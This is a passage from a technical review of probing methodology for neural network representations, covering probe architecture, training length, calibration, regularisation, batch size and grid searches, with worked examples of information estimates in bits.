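### Where linear probes and MLPs agree

A probe's depth and width matter little for most grammatical labels, such as the case of a noun or the tense of a verb. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) covers 247 such tasks, with 2,000 training examples each. Its standard probe had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. Doubling the width, adding a second hidden layer or removing the hidden layer changed the average accuracy by less than 0.25 points on both models tested. Gains on some tasks and losses on others could cancel out in this average.

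Recent work on larger models also often finds that MLP probes do only slightly better than linear ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), replacing a linear probe with a 256-unit MLP improved accuracy by at most about 0.75 points at the layers of interest. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares probes that detect whether a medical statement is true. It measures AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The average over four language models was 0.741 for linear probes and 0.763 for MLPs, and their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style.

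AUROC can't be converted into bits because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the probe more confident, which can raise or lower the information estimate.

A probe can also get worse while its accuracy barely changes. *MedProb* (2026) probes models on questions about medical images. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, switching from a linear probe to an MLP changed accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6%, but macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, fell from 82.3% to 71.3%. *MedProb* treats the similar accuracy as evidence that the relevant knowledge is linearly separable. But the fall in macro-F1 suggests that the MLP learned the rare labels badly, and results from a badly trained MLP can't rule out non-linear information.

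The amount of training data may explain some of these results. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes and MLPs on two datasets, using six models under two conditions. With 565 examples labelled by misconception, the MLP had the lower macro-F1 in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024. With 15,384 examples labelled by concept, the MLP had the higher macro-F1 in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets also differ in their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, but this pattern would appear if MLPs needed more data than linear probes to reach their best performance.

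### Where they part

The largest disagreements come from Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They probed language models just before the models began to answer a question, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The linear probes competed with MLPs that had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. For each level, they predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct, and separately what share of the answers would be correct:

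| What the probe predicts | Reasoning effort | Measure | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is correct | Low | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Medium | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| | High | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Share of answers correct | Low | Rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| | Medium | Rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| | High | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 |

At high effort, the MLP's AUROC is 0.12 above the linear probe's. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes the representation so that the signal remains in a non-linear form. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the MLP did worse than the linear probe at medium effort. The AUROC figures are also averages over three test sets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3% of those at high effort, so the probe had only two failures to identify. Ranking the 30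 problems at random would give an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.21, and a change of that size would move the three-set average by 0.07.

An MLP can reproduce any single linear score $s$ with two ReLU units, because $s = \max(0, s) - \max(0, -s)$. The family of 256-unit MLPs therefore contains every linear probe for this task, and its best member can't be worse than the best linear probe. The drop in rank correlation from 0.40 with the linear probe to 0.11 with the MLP has to come from training, and these probes had only 640 training problems. The linear probe still detects the signal, which counts against Lugoloobi and colleagues' suggestion that it may have become less accessible. They report a similar drop for a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where the AUROC was 0.91 with a linear probe and 0.56 with an MLP, on a dataset with 458 training problems.

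Non-linear probes sometimes help at one depth of a network and not at another. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes probes for spatial relations such as "left of" in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An MLP probe extracted more information than a linear probe in the early layers, but this advantage disappeared by layer 10. The baseline inputs for the same probes were simple lists of the words in each caption. On these, the linear probe scored 0.359 on the study's own metric and the MLP scored 0.218, so a more flexible probe can miss information that a linear one finds.

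### When the architecture changes a comparison

Researchers often care more about which of two representations has the higher estimate than about the size of either estimate. A larger probe can narrow the difference by doing some of the processing that the weaker representation lacks. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose context-processing layers had random, untrained weights. On dependency edges, the first layer of ELMo beat the untrained version by 9.8 points with a bilinear probe and 6.0 points with an MLP. On parts of speech, the differences were tiny, but the ranking changed with the probe. The second layer of ELMo scored higher than the untrained version with a linear probe (96.6% to 96.3%) and lower with an MLP (97.0% to 97.1%).

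Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tested 21 probe architectures on five representations and five language tasks. The architectures were a linear probe, four MLPs with one hidden layer of 32 to 256 units, and 16 MLPs with two hidden layers. The best probe was linear for 7 of the 25 combinations of task and representation, had one hidden layer for 10 and had two for 8. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that researchers can misjudge a representation if they use only one type of classifier, and propose instead studying how the labelled points are arranged in space.

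Some of that variety is probably noise. On one task, classifying the meanings of prepositions, the test set had 457 examples, so an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 2 points. The best architecture for BERT-base had two hidden layers and averaged 77.5%, while the linear probe's ten runs were between 75.9% and 76.6%. Zhou and Srikumar also chose the best architectures by test accuracy, which favours those that scored well by chance. The starting weights alone could matter more than the architecture. Ten runs of one two-layer MLP on BERT-large ranged from 64.3% to 72.2%, while no linear probe varied by more than 0.7 points.

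*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that non-linear probes raised accuracy overall but did not change which of two models scored higher or how accuracy rose and fell across layers. By contrast, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, found that the type of classifier sometimes substantially changed sentence-probing results. Researchers therefore need to check each comparison with more than one size of probe.

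### Activation functions

Few published sweeps vary the activation function. Hewitt and Liang, Choi and colleagues, and Zhou and Srikumar all used ReLU throughout. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, but compares its LeakyReLU probes only with linear ones. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) addresses the choice most directly, describing its probe as relatively insensitive to the activation function in the intermediate layers.

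There is better evidence on the difference between ReLU and no activation function. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, removing ReLU from the 50-unit probe changed average accuracy by less than 0.25 points. The ELMo results allow a similar comparison between a rank-10 linear probe and an MLP with 10 hidden units, which differ only in that the MLP applies ReLU to the 10 intermediate values. (One passage of Hewitt and Liang's paper gives the MLP 45 units, but the results table gives 10.) ReLU raised part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.0% to 97.2%, but it raised accuracy on the control task, which measures memorisation, from 64.0% to 80.6%.

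In theory, the choice among common non-linear activation functions should matter little for a wide probe. The family gap shrinks towards zero as a single hidden layer gets wider, provided the activation function is not a polynomial. ReLU, tanh (an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1) and GELU (a smooth function similar to ReLU) all meet this condition.

The choice of activation function can still affect how large the weights have to be. In the exclusive-or example, the label depends on whether two coordinates agree. If the probe has two hidden units, every weight has size 1, and the added constants take their best values, the estimate is 0.55 bits with ReLU, 0.53 bits with GELU, and 0 bits with no activation function. With tanh it is about 0.40 bits, because tanh limits how far apart the two labels' scores can be. All three non-linear probes approach 1 bit as their weights grow,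 so the differences among them are part of the learning gap. Weight decay or a short training run would make these differences visible.

An activation function on the output can limit the probabilities a probe assigns. Suppose a probe passes each of its two label scores through tanh before turning them into probabilities. The scores can then differ by at most 2, so no label can get a probability above 0.88. The cross-entropy loss on every example is therefore at least 0.18 bits, and the information estimate for a balanced binary label can't exceed 0.82 bits even if every prediction is correct. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* also notes that the final activation function is significant because it determines the range of possible probabilities.

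### Reading a capacity curve

A capacity curve shows how the held-out estimate changes as the probe gets wider or deeper. Usable information can't fall as the family grows, so any fall in the expected estimate comes from a larger learning gap. The curve's shape therefore partly indicates which gap is changing.

A plateau means that extra capacity no longer helps, as with parts of speech on ELMo, but it doesn't show that the estimate has reached the mutual information. In the exclusive-or example, linear probes of every rank would estimate 0 bits, while a probe with two ReLU units would recover almost the whole bit. A plateau can also arise when the family gap shrinks and the learning gap grows by the same amount. More training data would reveal this, because the wider probes would then give higher estimates than the narrower ones.

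If the curve is still rising at the largest probe, the family gap is still shrinking faster than the learning gap is growing. The last estimate is then a lower bound that a larger probe would probably improve. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, found both plateaus and rises in image classifiers. They measured how well a decoder, which serves as the probe, could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They used $R^2$, the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers, rather than bits.

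They computed the best linear decoder exactly, then added an MLP with GELU units whose output weights started at zero, so the larger decoder initially gave the same answers as the linear one. They stopped training early to prevent overfitting. With this design, a larger decoder is unlikely to perform far worse than the linear one, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' MLPs did. The design would work equally well for probes that predict labels.

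Spiridonov and colleagues tested MLPs 1, 4 and 16 times as wide as the layer's output. They decided beforehand to consider the results saturated if going from 4 to 16 times changed $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases. Only 63% of the 60 cases were below that threshold, so they treat their results as lower bounds. These included all 21 cases in which the layer had enough outputs to preserve its input, but only 44% of the other 39.

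They also trained decoders on shuffled targets to measure memorisation. This check failed too, with the held-out $R^2$ below their limit of 0.1 in only 58% of cases. This is puzzling, because a decoder shouldn't be able to predict randomly paired targets on new data, even if it has memorised the training pairs.

Their conclusions required a stable difference between trained and untrained layers. This difference had the same sign for the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases, and its size typically changed by 0.01. They report the linear results and treat effects smaller than about 0.01 as too sensitive to the decoder to interpret. The same approach suits information estimates. If the capacity curves of two representations never cross, their ranking doesn't depend on the size of the probe, at least within the range tested.

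A drop in accuracy as probes get larger reflects the training more than the representation. On the preposition task with BERT-large, each of Zhou and Srikumar's 20 MLPs had a lower average accuracy than the linear probe. If the training loss keeps improving with probe size while the held-out loss gets worse, the larger probes are overfitting. If the training loss also gets worse, the optimiser is failing to find weights that fit the data as well as a smaller probe does, and the learning rate is the first thing to check.

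How large a probe can be before it overfits depends on the size of its training set. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds how far a probe's training accuracy can exceed chance when it has to memorise $N$ random binary labels using weights that can store $P$ bits. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{P/N}$, so with four times the data, a probe needs four times the storage to keep the same bound. A width that avoids overfitting with 15,000 examples may be far too large with 500.

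Some researchers add a second curve for probes trained on random labels. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control model for how much of a task remained. They trained MLPs of increasing capacity on both true and shuffled labels, and the gap in performance remained large even for the largest probes. The probes' ability to fit arbitrary labels therefore does not fully explain their performance on the true ones.

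As a probe's capacity grows, its accuracy can stay flat while its estimate of the information in bits falls. This happens because an overfitting probe often becomes too confident before it starts choosing the wrong label more often. A researcher who chooses the width by accuracy would miss the drop in the estimate.

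## Learning rate, batch size, training length and regularisation

A probe of any size can become overconfident if it trains for long enough. A probe that stops training too early, or has a heavy penalty on its weights, is underconfident. Both faults lower the information estimate, often without changing accuracy.

### Training length and overconfidence

A probe that is right on 95% of held-out examples of a balanced binary label, and always gives its chosen label the same probability $c$, has a cross-entropy of $-0.95\log_2 c - 0.05\log_2(1-c)$. This is lowest at $c = 0.95$, where the information estimate is about 0.71 bits. The estimate drops to about 0.50 bits at $c = 0.999$ and 0.34 bits at $c = 0.9999$.

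Gradient descent keeps pushing $c$ upwards if the probe makes no mistakes on its training examples. To see how fast, suppose the probe's score is always $+k$ or $-k$, as in the exclusive-or example, and training adjusts only $k$. The odds on the chosen label are then $e^k$ to 1. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step adds $\eta/(1+e^k)$ to $k$, so after $t$ small steps from $k = 0$,

$$k + e^k \approx 1 + \eta t.$$

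Once $k$ is large, the odds grow in proportion to the number of steps:

| Probability of chosen label | Held-out cross-entropy (bits) | Information estimate (bits) | Steps at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 9 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 31 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 210 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is 95% in every row. The estimate is almost the same after 31 steps, when the probe is undertrained, as after 10,000, when it is overtrained. The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps, because only their product appears in the formula. At a learning rate of 0.001, 210 steps would give an estimate of 0.06 bits instead of 0.71.

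Training can also keep increasing the weights of real probes, which have thousands of them. A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional representation can fit any binary labelling of 4,097 examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. Once the probe fits every example, scaling up its weights and bias always lowers the training loss further.

Researchers have little published guidance on when to stop training a probe. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025) reports finding no literature on how many epochs a linear probe needs. The accuracy of its own linear probes, which predict where a tissue sample came from, generally did not improve after 20 epochs, or about 5,300 steps with 67,655 images and a batch size of 256. This stopping point may not suit estimates of information, because accuracy can be flat while the estimate is still rising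 or has already started to fall.

The same problem affects early stopping. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) stops training when validation accuracy has not improved for 10 epochs. For the probe in the table, accuracy is at its maximum from the first step, so this rule would stop training at an arbitrary level of confidence. Stopping on validation loss, as Hewitt and Liang did, would end training when overconfidence starts to raise the loss.

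Training probes to convergence under a weight penalty is another way to check whether a result depends on early stopping. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) does this for networks that process brain recordings, and the findings it rechecked still held on the same representations.

### Optimiser noise and the probe's batch size

Training a probe on 2,000 examples for 50 epochs takes 6,250 steps with a batch size of 16, but only 400 with a batch size of 256. A learning rate that works well with small batches can therefore leave a probe undertrained with large ones.

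Batch size also affects noise. Each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and the variance of this estimate is proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. The learning rate scales the error along with the rest of the step, so the weights jitter around their best values instead of settling there. For plain stochastic gradient descent near a minimum, the jitter raises the average loss by roughly

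$$\frac{\eta\, G}{4B} \text{ nats},$$

where $G$ is the average squared length of the gradient from a single example. Suppose a linear probe has 4,096 inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95 with 95% accuracy. Then $G$ is about 195. At a learning rate of 0.01, the jitter costs about 0.04 bits with a batch size of 16 and 0.003 bits with a batch size of 256. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training removes most of this cost.

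For a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps is also proportional to $1/B$. The distance travelled and the noise therefore both depend on $\eta/B$, which supports the common practice of scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) follows this practice, training linear probes in parallel at 16 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.5 for a reference batch size of 256, and dividing the rates by 4 for a batch size of 64 and by 16 for a batch size of 16. If the rule holds, batch size should matter little once the learning rate is well tuned. This arithmetic isn't exact for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

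There is almost no direct evidence on the effect of a probe's batch size. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* tests nine probes, with three learning rates and three random seeds, but keeps the batch size at 16. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five probes per encoder to average out the effects of starting weights, batch order and optimiser noise, all with a batch size of 256. Repeating the training measures how much results vary at that batch size, but not the effect of changing it. No published study seems to vary only the probe's batch size and report the held-out cross-entropy.

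Training can affect a comparison even when every setting is fixed. A learning rate that suits one representation may be far too low for another whose values are ten times smaller, so identical settings can produce different learning gaps. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* uses identical optimisation settings for all its models and layers and concludes that any differences reflect the representations rather than probe tuning, but different learning gaps could also contribute.

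### Calibration and temperature scaling

A probe is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that a label with a probability of 80% is correct 80% of the time. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard result that splits cross-entropy into two parts. *Calibration error* is the part that relabelling the classifier's outputs with the right probabilities would remove. *Refinement error* is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even then. Subtracting both from the label entropy gives a useful form of the expected information estimate:

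$$H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}(q) = I\big(q(R);Y\big) - \text{calibration error}.$$

Here $I(q(R);Y)$ is the mutual information between the probe's output and the label. It is 0.71 bits in every row of the table above, because the output always identifies the chosen label. The calibration error is zero at 95% confidence, 0.21 bits at 99.9% and 0.38 bits at 99.99%.

Temperature scaling, introduced in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), removes much of this error. After training, the researcher multiplies all the probe's scores by one positive number $\beta$, choosing the value that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of labelled examples. For the probe with 99.9% confidence, $\beta = 0.43$ lowers its confidence to 95% and raises the estimate back to 0.71 bits. The scaling never changes which label has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

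This correction is valid under either interpretation of the estimate. Multiplying the scores of a linear probe or an MLP by $\beta$ is the same as multiplying its output weights and biases by $\beta$, so the scaled probe belongs to the same family. Its held-out loss still gives a lower bound on mutual information, and often a better estimate of usable information because the learning gap is smaller.

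Researchers disagree about how often probes need this correction. *CCMI* (2019), which estimates information from a classifier's probabilities in a different way, gives the rule of thumb that classifiers trained on cross-entropy are well calibrated. But Berta and colleagues found that the calibration error and refinement error of an image classifier, ResNet-18, were lowest at different points in training, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither. Linear probes are usually logistic regressions with a weight penalty. For a mathematical model of these, Berta and colleagues proved that the two errors are lowest at different penalty strengths.

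They therefore recommend choosing the stopping point by the validation loss *after* temperature scaling, which approximates the refinement error, and then calibrating that classifier. In their experiments, this gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping across several architectures and data types. For a probe, it would give a higher information estimate from the same training run.

Temperature scaling can also make the choice of penalty less important. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) compares a classifier whose penalty was chosen to minimise loss with one whose penalty was chosen to minimise classification errors. After scaling, the two were about equally well calibrated.

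Calibration has also helped with information estimates outside probing. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, use the same subtraction to test whether a computer system's observable behaviour reveals secrets. They report that the version with calibrated probabilities effectively detected leaks from OpenSSL servers.

Temperature scaling can't recover information that the probe has failed to extract. A linear probe on the exclusive-or example gives an estimate of 0 bits at every temperature. Temperature scaling also can't correct a probe that favours one label too strongly, since that requires adding a constant to the scores. It needs its own labelled examples, because choosing $\beta$ on the test set would raise the estimate, although only slightly, since $\beta$ is a single number.

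*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that using a single temperature is also limiting because overconfidence can vary widely among examples. Suppose we test our probe on equal numbers of short and long sentences. It labels 99% of the short ones and 91% of the long ones correctly, but always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. The best single temperature gives an estimate of 0.71 bits, and a separate temperature for each group would raise it to 0.74. But a probe that adjusts its confidence to each example is more complex, and may no longer belong to the family of probes for which the researcher set out to measure usable information.

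### Choosing the strength of a penalty

An L2 penalty, the most common kind, adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss that training minimises. (With plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to weight decay.) Software for logistic regression usually sets its strength through a number $C$, where a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* writes out the quantity its probes minimise over $n$ training examples:

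$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}_i + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2Cn}.$$

For a fixed $C$, the penalty matters less as the training set grows. Setting $C = 1/n$ removes this effect, because it cancels $n$ in the formula above and leaves a penalty of $\lVert w \rVert^2/2$ however large the training set is. In *Refit the Probe*, this choice cut the probe's accuracy on one layer from 0.978 to 0.418, with 64,000 training examples and 11 classes. Anyone who saw only the lower accuracy might conclude that the layer held little information about the label.

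Some software minimises the sum of the losses on the $n$ training examples instead of their average. The best weights are the same, but the gradient is $n$ times larger, so a convergence check that uses a fixed gradient threshold can classify a finished fit as unfinished.

Several studies found that accuracy or ranking scores barely change over a wide range of penalties. The largest sweep is in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which probes TabPFNv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The sweep covers 45 datasets, 13 sets of representations, five seeds and five values of $C$ from 0.01 to 100. At every layer, mean accuracy at $C = 1$ was within 0.012 of its value at 0.1 and 10. At every penalty, accuracy rose by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9. Such a large, consistent rise is good evidence that the ninth layer makes the labels easier for a linear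 probe to predict.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the AUC of its hallucination probes varied by at most 0.8% for $C$ between 0.001 and 10. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) used an L1 penalty, which sums the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero. Their probes' AUROC levelled off at $C = 0.1$.

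These results don't show that an estimate in bits would be equally stable, because penalties mainly shrink the weights, which can lower confidence without changing accuracy or AUROC. If a stronger penalty halved all the scores of the calibrated probe with 95% accuracy, its confidence would drop from 95% to 81% and its estimate from 0.71 to 0.60 bits.

The range of penalties may also be too narrow. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, the penalty with the best validation score was the strongest or weakest available in 45 of 120 fits, even though the seven options ran from $C = 0.0001$ to 100. In such cases, a better value may lie outside the range. Dropout has received less attention than weight penalties, and Hewitt and Liang found that it did little to improve selectivity.

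### A stable score and a stable direction

Linear probes can have similar scores and very different weights, so a stable score does not show that the weights are stable. This matters because researchers often interpret a probe's weights as the direction in representation space in which the network encodes the label. *Detection Without Correction*, for example, concludes from its stable AUC that the "hallucination direction" is a robust linear feature.

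Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this with a logistic probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 for penalties from $C = 0.01$ to no penalty. They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each probe. The penalised probe shared 23 of these features with the unpenalised one at $C = 1$, 18 at $C = 0.1$ and only 4 at $C = 0.01$. Tiwari and colleagues dropped the logistic probe from their main analysis because the features it relied on were not well defined without an arbitrary choice of penalty. A top-30 list can change a lot when many features have similar weights, so the angle between the probes' directions would measure the change more directly.

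Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this instability can arise in regression probes, which predict a number instead of a label. They consider *ridge regression*, which minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$. If we describe the representations by their principal components (uncorrelated directions that together account for all the variation), the probe's weight on each component is

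$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target in the sample and $\sigma^2$ is its variance.

Suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 examples to predict a target with a variance of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relationship to the target, but sampling noise typically gives it a covariance of about 0.0001 with the target. Without a penalty, its weight is about 1.1. Another component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, but its weight is only 0.25, less than a quarter of the irrelevant component's. The irrelevant component's values are so small that it barely affects predictions, so the problem can't be detected from the score. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the irrelevant component's weight falls to 0.00009 and the useful one's to 0.19.

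Emneby and colleagues tested whether regularised probes find directions that have more influence on the network. They trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's representations of their names. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the model's prediction of the birth decade was from the second person's decade. Using the unpenalised probe's direction left the average squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The error fell to 7.1 with a penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and rose again with stronger penalties. A method that searches directly for the direction with the best intervention results reached 6.4.

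The probe's training error necessarily rose steadily with the penalty, so selecting the penalty by training error would always result in no penalty. Held-out error was more useful for Llama-2-7B, where it was 0.38 without a penalty and 0.28 with the penalty that worked best for interventions. But held-out error was misleading for a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The unpenalised probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the penalised probe's, yet changing the representation along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the transformer's output.

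Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its intervention results. That makes sense for finding a direction the network uses, but not for estimating information. The small transformer's representations contain information that the unpenalised probe can use on new data, whether or not the network uses it. A stronger penalty would make the probe miss some of that information. The evidence also comes from only two networks, and the theory does not cover logistic probes.

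The type of penalty also affects which neurons a probe relies on. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used an L1 penalty to select neurons that predict hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B. On biomedical questions, 8 of 348,160 neurons were enough for an AUROC of 0.974. When they switched to an L2 penalty, only 2 of those 8 were among the eight neurons with the largest weights. On two other datasets, the overlap was 1 of 10 and 0 of 4. An L1 penalty tends to select one neuron from a correlated group somewhat arbitrarily, while an L2 penalty spreads the weight across the group. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron.

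### The batch size of the probed model

"Batch size" can also mean the number of inputs that the probed network processes at once while researchers collect its representations. The same sentence can have slightly different representations in a batch of 4 and a batch of 16 because computers round after each operation. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of its terms, and graphics processors often use a different order for a different batch size.

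Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested how probes are affected by the batch size and number format used to compute representations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The batch sizes were 4, 8 and 16, and the formats were 32-bit floating point (float32) and two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Khatri trained 768 linear and MLP probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam text messages. Each probe was trained on representations computed in one format at a batch size of 4, then tested on the other combinations of format and batch size.

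In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved a representation by about 1% of its length. Float16 was about eight times more precise because it stores each number to three more binary digits. But its range is smaller, and Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed it, producing invalid values that Khatri had to exclude.

For representations of the last token in the prompt, these changes hardly affected the probes. In 1,392 comparisons, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, or 5 of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. Only 0.076% of individual predictions changed. In float32, changing the batch size altered no predictions in 201,960 comparisons.

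The effects were larger once the models began generating text. A tiny rounding difference can change which token is most likely, and the text after it may then differ. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token for 25% of inputs. Across all changes in batch size and format, 2.8% of probe predictions at that token changed. The rate was 12.9% when the generated text differed and 0.15% when it matched, so most of the changes came from differences in the text rather than from rounding in the representations. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled.

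Khatri doesn't report cross-entropy, but rounding should have little effect on information estimates from prompts, because the predictions that change are mostly those where the probe's top two labels had nearly equal probabilities. If the true label's probability drops from 51% to 49%, the prediction changes but the loss on that example rises by only 0.06 bits. For generated text, researchers comparing probe configurations can avoid the problem by saving one set of representations and using it for every configuration.

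Khatri trained every probe with a batch size of 256, so these measurements don't show the effect of changing it. Each probe was also trained with only one random seed. Repeating the procedure with that seed reproduced every accuracy exactly, so the differences come from how the model was run. But without results from other seeds, we can't tell whether starting a probe from different weights would change its accuracy by more or less than 0.47 points.

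## Running and reading a grid search

A *grid search* trains a probe with every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter, often with several random seeds per combination. Researchers use grid searches to find the best combination and to see how much an estimate depends on which combination they use. Many papers report only the best combination's score, which doesn't show how much the estimate varies across the others.

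### More than 10,000 configurations

Zhu and Rudzicz trained ReLU probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. They had between 177,000 and 341,000 training words per language and 15 to 17 tags. Besides the number of hidden layers and units, they varied three training settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.00005, 0.0001 |
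| Maximum gradient steps | 1,500; 3,000; 6,000; 12,000; 24,000; 96,000; no limit |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 |

Zhu and Rudzicz ran each configuration with four seeds, kept the version of each probe with the best validation loss, and averaged the test results. They also trained each configuration on two controls. One was a control task with random labels. The other used a *control function*, a transformation that removes chosen information from the representation. Their control function replaced the representations with random vectors. They judged a configuration by how much better it did on the real task than on the controls.

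Training for fewer than 24,000 steps, or about four passes through the data, could make a probe worse by this standard, while training for longer helped little. A weight decay of 0.01 was better than a larger one. Small probes generally did best, but linear probes, the smallest, did worse than probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units.

The 24,000-step threshold probably depends on the learning rates in the sweep, none of which was above 0.0001. A probe with a learning rate of 0.001 might need far fewer steps.

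The result for hidden units also supports a narrower conclusion than it appears to. A probe can have a large gap between its performance on the real task and on the control task because it is bad at memorising random labels, so the configuration with the largest gap need not have the highest information estimate.

Zhu and Rudzicz didn't test every combination of settings. They varied weight decay only with a limit of 24,000 steps, and they compared step limits only without weight decay. Weight decay and short training runs both keep the weights small, so the best weight decay may well be different at 3,000 steps, but the sweep didn't test this.

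### What a rank correlation of 0.16 means

Two of the criteria come from earlier papers. One is Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. The other is *gain*, which Pimentel and colleagues proposed: the gap in cross-entropy between the control function and the real representation. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two criteria have nearly identical errors when both use cross-entropy, and they expected them to favour the same probes. To test this, they ranked all the configurations by each criterion and computed the correlation between the rankings:

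| Criteria compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity and gain | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Control-task gap: accuracy and cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Control-function gap: accuracy and cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

All nine correlations are low, although the paper describes those in the first row as high because they are similar to those in the other two rows. Its reasoning is that accuracy and cross-entropy measure the same gap, so their agreement is a demanding standard. If two scores are roughly jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.16 means that they put a random pair of configurations in the same order about 55% of the time, and a correlation of 0.09 means 53%, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.16, the top configuration out of 10,000 on one criterion would typically be only about 0.65 standard deviations above average on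 the other, with a quarter of all configurations ahead of it.

The first row compares two measures that differ in both control and metric. Selectivity uses a control task and accuracy, while gain uses a control function and cross-entropy. The other rows show that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy scrambles the ranking even when the control stays the same. The low correlation between selectivity and gain is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of control produce different rankings. A direct test of the theory would measure both gaps in cross-entropy and correlate them, but Zhu and Rudzicz don't report that correlation.

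Their general advice on weight decay and probe size can still be right under both criteria. Plotting the average effect of one hyperparameter smooths out the differences between individual configurations that dominate a ranking of the whole grid. The correlations also give equal weight to badly trained probes that no researcher would choose.

### Three kinds of spread

Suppose a researcher trains the same grid of probes on several layers of a network. Let $\hat{I}_{\ell c s}$ be the information estimate for layer $\ell$, configuration $c$ and seed $s$. It can be split into five parts:

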